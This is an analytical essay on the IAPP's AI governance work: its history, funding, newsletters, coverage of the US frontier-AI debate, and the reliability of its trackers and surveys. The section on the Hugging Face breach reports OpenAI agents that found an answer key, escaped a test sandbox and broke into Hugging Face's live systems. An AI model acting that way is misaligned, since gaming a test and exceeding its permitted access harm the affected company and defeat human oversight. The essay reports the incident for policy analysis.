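# The IAPP's AI governance news, newsletters and certification for compliance professionals

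## What is the IAPP, and why did a privacy association take up AI?

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is a not-for-profit membership association for people who work on privacy, the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and related fields of law. It was founded in 2000 and is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, with an office in Brussels. According to its *About* page, it has more than 90,000 members in 155 countries and more than 160 local chapters. It trains and examines professionals, holds conferences, and publishes news and research. In May 2023 it opened an AI Governance Center, which now leads its work on AI.

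The association began small. McGrail, in *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight*, a history on the IAPP's own site, put the membership in 2000 at about 100, at a time when most large companies had no privacy officer. Agnes Bundy Scanlan, the first chair of the board, recalled that when her employer, Fleet Bank, suggested the job to her, she asked what it was. By December 2002, according to Bryant, in *Celebrating 20 years*, the body had 300 members and the name International Association of Privacy Officers, and it had just hired J. Trevor Hughes as executive director. Hughes still runs it. Membership reached 30,000 in 2017 and 75,000 in 2022. (In May 2025 the IAPP advertised "100,000+ professionals" where it now gives 90,000 members. "Professionals" is a looser word, so the two figures do not establish a decline.)

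New laws, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), drove much of this growth and changed who joined. The early members were mostly lawyers and specialists, but by 2017 people in human resources, marketing and information technology were having to take on data protection work too. McGrail gives the example of the 30,000th member, a projects manager at a telecoms association in Brussels who had no background in the subject and joined to get training. Something similar happened with AI a few years later.

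US tax law classes the IAPP as a business league, a type of organization that exists to improve conditions in a line of business. Chambers of commerce are in the same category. The IAPP is not a charity, and gifts to it are not tax-deductible. It also describes itself as policy neutral. *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, a background note from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, explains this as not lobbying for any position on privacy issues.

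### Compliance work and AI governance

A compliance professional makes sure an organisation follows the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to it. Privacy staff do this for personal data, checking what the organisation collects about people, why it needs the data, who sees it and how long it is kept. Solove (2026), in *How AI Relates to Privacy*, interviewed the consultant Amy Worley, who described the core skills as mapping how data flows through a company, spotting the risks, teaching managers to take responsibility for specific risks, and monitoring what happens afterwards. A standard tool is the privacy impact assessment, a written review of what a new system will do with personal data, whom it could harm and which safeguards it needs.

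AI governance applies the same kind of internal control to AI. The IAPP study *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, by LaLonde and Kanthasamy, defines it as the guidelines and practices an organisation follows to ensure that it develops, deploys or uses AI responsibly. Houlihan's *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* calls for each use of AI to have a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support its approval.

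Before a company buys software that ranks job applicants, someone has to find out what data the vendor used to build it, whether it treats equally qualified men and women alike, and which laws on automated hiring apply. The company also has to decide who may overrule the ranking and who will check the results six months later. Requests are seldom this clear. *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* draws on Gu's experience as security chief of a company's China business, where the process starts when a sales team wants to summarise customer feedback or a legal team wants to get through contracts faster.

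### The founding of the AI Governance Center

The center opened on 10 May 2023, a little over five months after ChatGPT's release. The IAPP reported in a letter to members that its board had approved the plan unanimously. In its press release, the IAPP (2023) promised a weekly newsletter, an annual conference starting in Boston that November, and a new training course and certification. The certification became the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, or AIGP.

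The launch included a 17-member advisory board. Five members were chief privacy officers, from Microsoft, Google, IBM, eBay and the sports retailer Fanatics. Three were partners in law firms, and three were academics from Oxford, Brown and Ohio State. Two were officials from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The rest were consultants, a compliance chief and the president of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that develops certifications for AI systems. The members were people who write and apply rules, and judging by their titles, few built or tested models for a living.

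### Do privacy skills carry over to AI?

The IAPP argues that privacy staff already assess the risks that a system poses to the people whose data it handles, and that their methods carry over to AI because the two fields ask for many of the same things. Explainability, fairness, security and accountability are principles of responsible AI and also requirements in privacy law, according to the IAPP's *Privacy and AI Governance Report* (2023). The report, produced with the consultancy FTI, also found that companies had begun to act on this overlap. More than half of the respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance were building it on top of a privacy programme, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. Hughes also argued in Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance* that principles and risk frameworks come to nothing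 "if there aren't people inside organizations who will do the work".

This argument relies heavily on the "more than half" figure, which has a thin basis. The IAPP and FTI interviewed people at organisations in six industries and held workshops and survey sessions with 120 "privacy thought leaders" at an IAPP retreat in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so many of the respondents were senior privacy people with ties to the IAPP. The figure also covers only respondents who were already designing something, but the IAPP left out that limit in the report's key takeaways and referred simply to "organizations". CPO Magazine's *IAPP Report* gives a more modest picture of the same study. It says the organisations with the most early success were building on strong privacy programmes but made up only 20% of respondents. Another 10% had no plans, and the remaining 70% were about to begin or were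 partway through.

A larger survey had similar results. Between May and July 2023, the IAPP asked its members 43 questions and received more than 500 responses from over 50 countries. It reported that 57% of privacy functions had taken on extra responsibility for AI governance. The respondents were again the IAPP's own members, and according to the IAPP's (2023) summary, the accounting and consulting firm EY sponsored the main report on the survey. AI work does seem to have been going to privacy officers in companies that had them. But a survey of privacy professionals can't establish how often it went to engineers or risk managers elsewhere, and being given the work doesn't prove that privacy officers could do it.

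At the launch, Hughes told Tech Brew that privacy staff had "massively transferable skills", but he acknowledged that AI raised issues outside their usual work: algorithmic bias, fairness, testing for discrimination, content moderation and intellectual property.

Model evaluation, meaning the systematic testing of what a model does, is probably the widest gap. A privacy review of the hiring tool will establish whether the vendor may lawfully hold applicants' CVs and when it must delete them. Finding out whether the tool marks women down requires statistics and software testing. Someone has to run a set of test applications through it, compare the scores between groups, decide how large a difference is acceptable, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model. Companies in the 2023 report were already struggling to obtain tools that detect bias consistently. Privacy habits can even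 get in the way. Many of the organisations had trouble reconciling data minimisation, the rule that a company should collect no more personal data than it needs, with the large data sets that training a model requires.

Worley, who holds an AI governance certification and is generally optimistic about privacy teams, sees a similar weakness in them. Worley told Solove that too many privacy people deal with the security part of an assessment by writing a stock phrase about adequate measures and moving on.

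The IAPP's reply is that people can learn the skills they lack. LaLonde and Kanthasamy acknowledge that AI governance needs its own professionals, even if it shares some skills with privacy. In their survey, 33% of respondents named a lack of training and certification as a key obstacle, and 31% named a complete lack of qualified people. In May, the IAPP (2026) also added technical expertise by appointing Dylan Gilbert as senior fellow for privacy engineering, to deepen its work on how governance is built into the design of systems.

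This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the original claim. If AI governance is a separate domain with its own training, then a background in privacy is only a head start. The IAPP also earns money from this answer. A privacy officer who has taken a course should be able to commission an evaluation of the hiring tool and notice when the vendor's report leaves the question unanswered. Running the evaluation is a different job. For the most capable general-purpose models, testers look for dangerous abilities as well as bias, which is specialist work that has little in common with privacy work.

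### Leadership and a wider mission

The center had no director for its first five months, until the IAPP (2023) appointed Ashley Casovan as managing director on 12 October to shape its content and speak for the association on AI. Her background was in government rather than privacy law. After working for the city of Edmonton, she moved to the Canadian federal government, where she led the development of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sets rules for the government's own use of AI. The IAPP describes the directive as the world's first national policy of its kind. She then ran the Responsible AI Institute.

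In a profile the IAPP published soon after she joined, Casovan defended the directive as still sound but noted that its drafters did not have tools like ChatGPT in mind, and that generative systems bring different harms and need different remedies. She called what the IAPP had done for privacy professionals "an incredible formula" and wanted to extend it to people from other fields. According to the IAPP's *What makes an AI governance professional*, her work since then has included the training and certification, the AI conferences, a textbook and a draft framework of the skills the job requires.

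The parent body, the IAPP (2024), announced in September that it had also expanded its mission beyond the privacy profession to include AI governance and digital responsibility. Digital responsibility is its umbrella term for privacy, AI governance and cybersecurity law. It shortened its official name to "IAPP" and opened a Cybersecurity Law Center under Jim Dempsey. It explained that companies face overlapping and conflicting digital rules and want to manage them together. By October 2026 it was also assembling advisers for a Legal AI Initiative on the use of AI in legal services, according to its *AI in Legal Services Advisory Board* page.

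Hughes and Casovan are both still in their posts. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2 December 2026), Casovan argued that the people who buy and use AI systems help shape them alongside the developers, and that independent audits and evaluations need people to carry them out. In February the IAPP (2026) named Barbara Cosgrove of the business software company Workday as chair of its board and added a director from OpenAI, Jessica Lee. The other directors it lists include people from Google, Apple and Volkswagen and partners in several large law firms. Companies that AI rules will bind are therefore well represented on the board, whose members are unpaid.

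### Who pays for the work

The IAPP lives by selling services. ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals* collects its US tax filings, which give these figures in millions of dollars:

| Year | Total revenue | Revenue from services | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 62.5 | 49.1 | 23.0 |
| 2020 | 40.0 | 29.2 | 8.7 |
| 2021 | 42.2 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| 2022 | 58.3 | 53.6 | 4.5 |
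| 2023 | 62.9 | 59.3 | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 71.3 | 63.7 | 11.2 |

The IAPP earned 89% of its 2024 revenue from services. Most of the rest came from asset sales and investments, and it reported no donations. It ended the year with net assets of $94.7 million, and Hughes earned about $1.2 million.

The share of service revenue that comes from AI is unknown because the filings do not divide that revenue between membership, exams, courses and events. Intellispect's *International Association of Privacy Professionals*, which reproduces parts of the 2023 filing, gives a hint of their scale. It lists 297 employees, about $10 million spent on conferences and meetings, and $1.3 million paid to Pearson for administering exams.

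Advertisers and sponsors also pay the IAPP. The letter announcing the AI Governance Center has an advertisement for the software company RadarFirst midway through. A week before the launch, the web conference on the IAPP's *Report on responsible AI and privacy governance* (2023) carried the line "Brought to you by FTI Consulting".

An association with this income gains from new regulation, whatever the rules contain. In *After 25 Years, IAPP Leader Sees Demand Skyrocketing*, a Business NH Magazine interview from when the IAPP had 75,000 members, Hughes predicted that a national US privacy law would bring an explosion in demand for privacy staff. He also expected significant growth for the IAPP, which would train them. The same reasoning applies to AI laws. This doesn't make the IAPP's account of those laws wrong, but an organisation can stay neutral on what a law contains and still benefit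 when its readers believe they need training.

The center has its own corporate backers, which the IAPP calls foundational supporters. The IAPP's *AI Governance Foundational Supporters* page describes them as companies that use its tools and training to develop their own staff, which makes them closer to bulk customers than to donors. The IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023) lists the first of them, including Google, IBM, Microsoft, Pfizer and several large law firms. Together they committed to training more than 1,000 employees, an average of a little over 20 each. Workday, Google and the law firm Baker McKenzie are on that list and also have people on the IAPP's current board.

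Some supporters sell AI governance software to the same compliance staff whom the IAPP trains. Credo AI, Enzai and Transcend were on the first list. OneTrust (2023) joined on 2 November, during the IAPP's Boston conference, with a press release that also advertised its new product for inventorying AI systems and assessing their risks. Enzai announced its support on a website that offers a similar product. The IAPP's *AI governance* page lists Navrina Singh, the founder and chief executive of Credo AI, among the center's advisers, alongside lawyers from OpenAI, Cohere and Oracle. Hughes said at the launch that the advisers would give input on the training and certification. A seller of governance software can therefore influence how its likely buyers learn the subject, though the board only advises.

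## What do the newsletters and news desk publish, and how do they frame AI?

The IAPP covers AI in email newsletters and in a news section on its website. Its main AI publication is the AI Governance Dashboard, a free newsletter sent every Wednesday. The Daily Dashboard, sent on weekdays, covers AI alongside privacy and the rest of what the IAPP calls digital responsibility.

### The newsletters and their readers

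On the sign-up page for the IAPP's *AI Governance Dashboard*, a reader can choose from twelve mailings. Seven of them carry news:

| Newsletter | When it goes out | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Dashboard | Wednesdays | AI governance news and resources, plus the IAPP's own courses and products |
| Daily Dashboard | Monday to Friday | The day's headlines from around the world |
| Asia-Pacific digest | Fridays | Regional news |
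| Canada digest | Fridays | National news |
| Europe digest | Fridays | Data protection, AI governance and related news |
| US digest | Fridays | National news |
| Latin America digest | First Tuesday of the month | Regional news, in Spanish |

An eighth mailing covers the state of the privacy industry and lists jobs. The other four promote the IAPP's local meetings, conferences, training and products.

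The IAPP also uses its AI newsletter for marketing. Its *AI Governance Center* page invites people to subscribe to follow the news and "learn about our new offerings". For people who already hold a qualification, the director's column in the newsletter can count towards continuing professional education credits, as Casovan's July 2026 column does.

Readership is hard to establish. On its *Sponsorship and advertising* page, the IAPP offers advertisers "70,000 subscribers every day". An older IAPP advertising page listed 65,000 for the Daily Dashboard. There appears to be no audited figure, and no published one for the AI newsletter alone. Many subscribers also leave newsletters unopened. The IAPP tells advertisers that 87% of its members buy privacy management technology and 65% use outside legal services.

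There is little evidence about who cites or republishes the coverage. The IAPP calls itself "a Google news source" on its page for *The Daily Dashboard*, and it offers journalists its experts for comment. Tech Brew and Business NH Magazine have both interviewed Hughes, but an interview is different from citing or republishing the news desk's reporting.

### Who writes the articles

The IAPP publishes staff news reports on its website without a label. It labels columns and contributed essays "Opinion", and practical articles for members "Analysis" and "Member".

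In *How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively*, a member-only analysis, Kadlecová and the consultant František Nonnemann start from the point that a company's duties under the GDPR depend on what it does with an AI tool, and how risky that is, rather than on the tool. The same chatbot might tidy up meeting notes in one department and summarise medical records in another. Recording every use would create too much paperwork for staff, so they advise companies to group similar uses into scenarios, screen new uses by risk and link the results to their existing data-processing records.

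Contributed opinion pieces are looser, and the author's job matters more. Houlihan works for IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign companies to the country. In November he told US businesses that building skills in AI governance would help them operate in Europe and expand the work of their Irish teams. That may be true, but IDA Ireland also wants them to do this. The IAPP prints his job title above the article, so readers can take his possible bias into account.

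Nine items from September to November 2026, including these two, give an idea of the mix. They come from searches and are not the IAPP's full output, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

White's news report *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* is the only one of the nine that is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Four others are about the use of AI inside organisations or the law that applies to it. They are the articles by Kadlecová and Houlihan, Ebiseni's *AI Use Toolkit* (ready-made AI prompts for privacy staff), and the October update of the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* by Jones, Simpson and Denney (2023).

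Three more are about privacy. Bracy reported an admission that Washington state is behind on privacy law (*Washington's attorney general reflects on state's privacy legislation and enforcement*). Zweifel-Keegan discussed General Motors' $220 million settlement with state enforcers over drivers' data (*A view from DC*, 30 October). Klein profiled a researcher who works on using sensitive data without exposing the people in it (*Notes from the IAPP Canada*). The last of the nine, by Roccia, covers AI, cybersecurity and digital governance (*A view from Brussels*).

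Two of these items are staff news, three are columns by people who lead the IAPP's regional work, three come from outside practitioners, and the ninth, the tracker, has both staff and outside contributors. Three of the nine grew out of the IAPP's own conferences. The member label appears on the analysis, the toolkit and the tracker, but not on any of the news or opinion. These items suggest that the IAPP charges for its working tools but not for its commentary. The IAPP tells visitors only that "certain content" in its Resource Center is for members.

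The desk also relies heavily on other outlets' reporting. The IAPP has called the Daily Dashboard the privacy industry's "premier clipping service", and White's report of 14 September consists largely of news from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and other outlets about OpenAI's plans, a resignation at Anthropic and reactions in China. This saves readers time, but the original story is the better source for anything important.

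### What "policy neutral" means

Each of the opinion pieces opens with an editor's note in which the IAPP says it is policy neutral and publishes opinion so that members can hear a broad range of views. This disclaimer is ordinary for an outsider's essay but harder to interpret when the writer runs part of the association. The IAPP hired Casovan partly to speak for it on AI, and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan heads its Washington office, so readers will reasonably take their columns as a guide to what the IAPP thinks.

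The note's wording doesn't reliably show whether a columnist works for the IAPP. The note on the autumn columns by Roccia and Klein refers to "contributed opinion pieces", although Roccia is the IAPP's managing director for Europe and Klein is its country leader for Canada, as well as a partner at the firm nNovation. The note on the December columns by Casovan and Zweifel-Keegan omits the word "contributed".

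The IAPP as a body probably takes no side on particular bills but lets its directors argue under their own names. Zweifel-Keegan treated the General Motors settlement as evidence that consumer privacy laws strengthen enforcement. In July Casovan wrote that legal requirements would give companies "a solid foundation" for governing AI. Neither was campaigning for a bill, but both assumed that such rules are useful, and the IAPP's income depends on employers thinking so too.

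Contributors can question the profession's habits. *AI governance beyond compliance*, an August essay by Ravindra, a software developer, accepts that audits and documented policies matter but argues that preserving human agency is the greater long-term challenge. Ravindra wants governance to do more. None of the opinion pieces mentioned here argues that companies need less governance, but there are too few of them to show that the IAPP never publishes that view.

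### Reporting the US safeguards debate

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier models. On 16 September politicians and company representatives argued about the idea at a Politico summit. White covered the debate the next day in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*.

The speakers disagreed sharply. David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of advisers on science and technology, called the idea that humanity will go extinct a "hoax". Representative Greg Casar wanted to pause the most dangerous research and set up a federal agency. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that would handle any Senate bill, said it was naive to expect China to hold back because the United States had.

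The account of the bills is the useful part for a compliance reader. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a proposal that could require companies to get government approval before launching certain models. House members were examining a bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with particular attention to third-party testing. White also quoted Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, who said it was good for businesses to know "the rules of the road". The article gives the impression that some rules are coming and that developers can live with them. The summary above it goes further and describes policymakers and developers as having "agreed" to focus on transparency and safety. White opens by describing them as divided, which fits the quotations better.

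White sets Sacks's "hoax" beside Casar's alarm without giving the reader much help in choosing between them. The article has little on why developers think their models could become dangerous, although White's report from three days earlier had given some of Amodei's reasons, including agents that go rogue and AI that improves itself. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

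Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, judging by its title, targets AI far more capable than people. White explains the bill as a response to fears that AI could exploit weaknesses in organisations' systems and breach sensitive data. Those concerns are real, and privacy staff will recognise them, but a reader who knew the bill only from this article might take it for a data security measure.

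### The Hugging Face breach

White's article also covered the summer's main AI security incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, told the summit that it was "too easy" to blame the agent and conclude that nobody was responsible. In his view, whoever is behind such an attack has to be accountable.

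Casovan had covered the breach in more detail in July and called it the first major fully autonomous cyberattack. In Casovan's account, two OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment, or sandbox, when they worked out that Hugging Face held an answer key. They then found a way out of the sandbox and got into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services.

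Casovan offered several possible explanations without choosing between them, including unexpected abilities, poor prompting, weak regulation and inadequate alignment, meaning a failure to make a model pursue the aims its developers intended. Whatever the cause, Casovan wrote, companies that use these models need defences that match what the models can do, and should plan for such incidents when they buy AI. After OpenAI published two technical reports on the incident, Kahn (2026) similarly wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, that all companies should rethink how they secure AI agents.

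White's two September reports appeared after OpenAI's, but they treat the breach mainly as background to the policy debate. OpenAI's reports are a better source for the technical detail.

### AI that helps to build AI

In *A view from DC* on 4 December, Zweifel-Keegan explained how recursive self-improvement had become a subject for lawmakers. The term means using AI to build better AI, in a loop that could eventually sustain itself.

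The first laws on frontier AI treat a model as a finished product. They typically use computing power to define which models they cover, and they require developers to evaluate a model before release, publish a safety framework and report incidents. Zweifel-Keegan's examples are California's SB 53, similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the top tier of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

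He sees two weaknesses in the approach. Computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, and an inspection before release can miss risks that arise between releases, when a company may already be using its newest model to develop the next one.

Zweifel-Keegan supports this with a November report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR concluded that public evidence could not rule out a drastic acceleration of AI research within a couple of years. In that scenario, people could no longer understand new systems well enough to react to catastrophic risks. He quotes the conclusion accurately, but "could not rule out" is much weaker than a forecast, and he doesn't discuss the measurements behind it. He also cites covert tests by the Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress. Its prompts to four popular AI platforms produced feasible plans for attacks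 that would harm national security and the economy. This is good evidence that released models have weak built-in safeguards, but it has little to do with self-improvement.

The newer proposals try to control the speed of development. Amodei's plan includes risk assessments during training, outside testers who can block a model, and a limit of 60 to 90 days on using a new frontier model to improve its successors. A House bill, the RSI Safety Act, would make developers report quarterly on how far they have automated their research and how much human oversight remains. A report that California's governor commissioned would add to those disclosures the share of computing power that goes to automated research.

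This suggests that regulators may soon ask about a developer's internal research as well as its products. Zweifel-Keegan also warns that recursive self-improvement is still "a loosely defined concept", which is a serious problem for anyone drafting a law to limit it. The reporting duties would fall on developers, but a bank or hospital that buys their models would be affected indirectly, for instance if a speed limit delayed a version it was waiting for.

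### Catastrophic risk and high-risk systems

Casovan had approached the same debate from the buyer's side two days earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Amodei had just published essays about keeping people in control of AI. Casovan had returned from the IAPP's Brussels congress, where a panel on AI assurance (checking and vouching for AI systems) had found that it needed to separate "catastrophic" from "high-risk".

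"Catastrophic risk" and "high-risk" classify different things. Catastrophic risk is the danger of very large-scale harm from the most capable models, including people losing control of them. "High-risk" is a legal category in the EU AI Act that depends on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because it can unfairly deny people work, even if it is a simple program that could never threaten anyone outside the hiring process. A powerful model still in the laboratory might be dangerous on a vast scale without being high-risk, because nobody has yet put it to a use on the Act's list.

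According to Casovan, catastrophic risk dominates discussion in the United States, especially on the coasts, while other regions give more weight to harms from systems already in use. This is a fair generalisation, though the Act also has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, as Zweifel-Keegan's list shows. Casovan also reports concern among the panel that fear of catastrophe "can overshadow current issues with AI adoption". She doesn't name a current problem that has lost money or attention this way, so the concern is an impression from one discussion.

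Casovan then finds common ground between the two camps: both want people to direct the growth of AI, stay involved throughout a system's life, and carry out independent audits. They agree on audits, but they mean partly different things by control. At a company that uses the hiring software, human control means that a recruiter can understand a ranking and overrule it, while at a laboratory whose models help to design their successors, it means that staff can notice and stop a process that may be moving faster than they can follow. In METR's scenario, people can no longer do that, and giving someone formal responsibility wouldn't restore the ability. Casovan accepts that the two kinds of risk may need different remedies, but doesn't go into the measures Amodei proposed.

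There is a good case for concentrating on high-risk systems, because the IAPP's readers have legal duties now and can act on them. A privacy officer can ask the maker of hiring software for its test results, but has no say in how OpenAI trains a model. The EU's transparency rules for AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. Under this year's amendments to the AI Act, the requirements for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from August 2028 to systems under Annex I, such as AI in regulated products.

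The case against is that many of those readers work for companies that depend on frontier models. A fault in such a model, or an attack by one, can affect its customers and suppliers, as happened with Hugging Face. Requiring government approval before launch would affect when customers could get a new model, even if the requirement placed no duty on them. Once a company gives a frontier agent access to its files and accounts, its own risk assessment has to consider the agent's tendency to break out of its limits.

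Casovan's July advice about defences recognises this, so the framing works reasonably well as a division of labour, but it is a weaker argument for worrying less about frontier AI. Catastrophic risk was also the main subject of only one of the nine autumn items in the IAPP's own coverage, which gives little support to the fear that it will crowd out everyday problems.

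## How reliable are the IAPP's law trackers and its surveys of companies?

Compliance staff can use the IAPP's trackers to find AI laws that might apply to them, and its surveys to compare their company with others. The trackers are good indexes, but they leave out some important laws and go out of date between editions. The surveys are less reliable because they mostly reach the IAPP's own audience, and their best-known AI figures date from spring 2024.

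### What the trackers record

The Global AI Law and Policy Tracker covers 29 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. The January 2026 edition has a table for each, with four columns: AI laws and policies, the responsible authorities, other relevant laws such as privacy acts, and the wider context, including which international agreements the country has joined. The IAPP doesn't claim to list every AI initiative, even in those 29 jurisdictions.

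The entries are short summaries with links, and the links vary in quality. The Argentina entry links to the congress's own text for a 2024 AI bill, but to a note by the law firm Dentons for the government's recommendations on trustworthy AI. It records that congress began debating the bill in August 2024 but leaves out what happened next.

The state tracker is more systematic. The IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), a chart last updated on 3 March, has one row for each bill or pair of matching bills. Each row shows the bill's progress, the kind of AI it covers, and which of 12 types of duty it contains, such as impact assessments, staff training or outside review. Numbers in the boxes show whether a duty falls on the developers of an AI system, the organisations that deploy it or its distributors. In March it listed eight signed laws in five states and 55 active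 entries in 22 states.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect private-sector AI directly or indirectly, of which 20 passed. The IAPP's count is much lower. The two counts cover different years, but the IAPP also leaves out bills that bind only government, bills that set up task forces, and laws confined to one sector.

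The chart's most important omission is sectoral laws. The IAPP's notes mention two examples, New York City's Local Law 144 and an Illinois act, which apply only to employment. A company buying software to rank job applicants would not find either in the chart itself. The gap may be growing. The IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reported that lawmakers were turning from broad bills to narrower ones on subjects such as chatbots, health systems and algorithmic pricing.

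A check mark in the IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) is only a rough guide to what a bill requires. One column covers both explaining an automated decision to the person affected and reporting an incident to the government, which are very different tasks. The tracker's web page warns that bills with the same check mark don't necessarily impose identical obligations.

The IAPP's *Tools and Trackers* page also lists a compliance matrix for the EU AI Act and a guide to the next steps of its implementation. The *Resources* page has a regulatory directory for the Act, and labels the directory and both trackers as member-only.

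### How entries go out of date

The IAPP handled New York's RAISE Act carefully in the March edition of its state chart. The chart lists the act as a signed law on foundation models, with three types of duty for developers. The bill linked in the row was about to be amended under an agreement with the governor, and the IAPP noted this in a footnote.

The row still lacks most of what a company would need to know. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reported in November that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also described a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, which isn't among the March chart's twelve entries for that state. This isn't an error, because Illinois didn't enact the law until July, but a company still relying on the March edition would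 have missed it.

The updates don't seem to follow a regular timetable. At the end of 2024, Sentinella (2024) noted in *Tracking evolving policy paradigms in a hallmark year for AI governance* that the global tracker was last updated in February, before the EU had passed the AI Act. Later editions include January and October 2026. Old copies also stay in circulation. The law firm Skadden hosts an August 2023 edition of the IAPP's *Global AI Legislation Tracker* (2023), which describes the first AI Safety Summit as a future event.

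The tracker's deadlines are the information most likely to be out of date. In February 2026, Simpson reported in an IAPP article on the tracker's latest full update that the EU was considering a pause to part of the AI Act. The EU has since moved the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, a change made after the tracker's January edition. A compliance officer can use the tracker to find out that a rule exists, but needs the amended Act for the current date.

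### The AI Governance Profession Report

The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, co-written with the software company Credo AI and published in April 2025, examines in detail how companies organise AI governance. Its figures come from the IAPP's governance survey of spring 2024, a year earlier. The survey included 25 questions on AI and had more than 670 respondents in 45 countries and territories. Of these, 65% worked for organisations based in North America and 24% for organisations based in Europe.

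The report also includes case studies of seven companies: Mastercard, TELUS, Boston Consulting Group, Kroll, IBM, Randstad and Cohere. Several sell AI or advice about it. Kroll, for instance, was expanding its consulting practice on AI risk.

The main survey results were:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Organisation is working on AI governance | 77% |
| AI governance is a top-five strategic priority | 47% |
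| Organisation has an AI governance committee | 39% |
| Somewhat or totally confident of complying with the EU AI Act | 52% |
| AI governance budget is less than sufficient | 64% |

The 52% who were confident were predicting how they would cope with duties that nobody yet had, since the AI Act didn't enter into force until August 2024. The 52% is also a share of all respondents, including the 23% who said the Act didn't apply to their organisation. Among the rest, about two thirds were confident.

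The budget result is the opinion of people who would probably benefit from a bigger budget, but their answers vary plausibly with budget size. Among respondents with budgets between $100,000 and $1 million, 70% called the budget insufficient, compared with 31% of those with budgets above $5 million.

The report's executive summary opens by claiming that AI governance "has proved its value to organizations". The survey can't establish that, and 61% of respondents said that a lack of tangible metrics made it hard to report on AI governance. Sentinella, who co-wrote the report, told Treasury & Risk (2025) that the benefit is hard to measure without a specific return on investment. In the same article, Joe Jones, the IAPP's research director, suggested that staff asking for more money might do better to argue that AI governance "will help innovation" than to cite compliance duties. That argument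 may help get a budget approved, but most respondents didn't have the evidence to support it.

### Do only 1.5% of organisations have enough staff?

A widely repeated finding from the report is that only 1.5% of organisations have enough AI governance staff. It comes from ten people. According to the IAPP, 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no additional staff in the next 12 months. (The accompanying chart gives 2%, and other figures in it suggest that only about 615 people answered the question. The difference is trivial.)

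The answers are harder to interpret because the IAPP doesn't print the exact question and describes the results in two ways. In one place it reports them as the number of people an organisation expects to "task" with AI governance, 9.8 on average, and in another as additional staff. The infographic published with the report uses both descriptions side by side.

If the question was about the total number of people a company will need, a company that already has six people working on AI governance and answers "six" has no shortage. An answer of zero would mean that nobody had to do the work, so it would be no surprise that only ten respondents gave it. The 1.5% would then not measure satisfaction with staffing.

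If the question was about additional people, the company wants to add six and double its team. That may or may not be a shortage of workers, depending on whether it would hire them. The company might want to hire all six, or it might give the work to six existing employees in its legal and IT departments, in which case they would need time and training but it would have no vacancies to fill. If every respondent meant new hires, an average of 9.8 across some 615 organisations would come to about 6,000 jobs.

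That last reading is very hard to believe, because only 8% of organisations (about 54 of the 671) were recruiting an AI governance professional. They would have had to hire more than 100 people each to fill 6,000 jobs. The IAPP also noted that most teams were small and saw "no indication" that they would grow significantly in 2025. The recruitment question was about the present and the staffing question about the year ahead, so some hiring could have come later, but it is very unlikely to have reached 6,000 jobs.

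Plans of this kind are a poor guide to what companies will do. In its 2023 survey with EY, the IAPP reported that 60% of organisations had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within 12 months. The Profession Report, which draws on a survey from the next spring, said that very few had a stand-alone department for the work. A "function" can sit inside another department, so the two findings don't strictly conflict, but they give quite different impressions of how much companies were building. The IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* found a similar gap between need and hiring in privacy teams. In that report, 70% of respondents said that a lack of the right skills or resources limited their work, but only 38% worked at companies with plans to recruit.

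The likeliest explanation is that most organisations expected to give AI governance tasks to people they already employed. The IAPP suggests this too, when it says that staff may be coming from related fields inside the company. There may well be a shortage, but it would be mainly of time and training. (The IAPP sells training, so this reading suits it as well.)

A better measure of the shortage is the 31% of respondents who named a lack of qualified AI professionals as an obstacle. The executive summary gives 23.5% instead, without explaining the difference. The lower figure is probably a share of all respondents and the higher one a share of the 77% already working on AI governance, because 23.5 is about 31% of 77. The 2023 survey also found 31% for a similar question. A shortage reported by about three in ten respondents is a real problem, but that share is far below the 98.5% that the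 staffing figure implies.

### Who answered, and what the correlations can show

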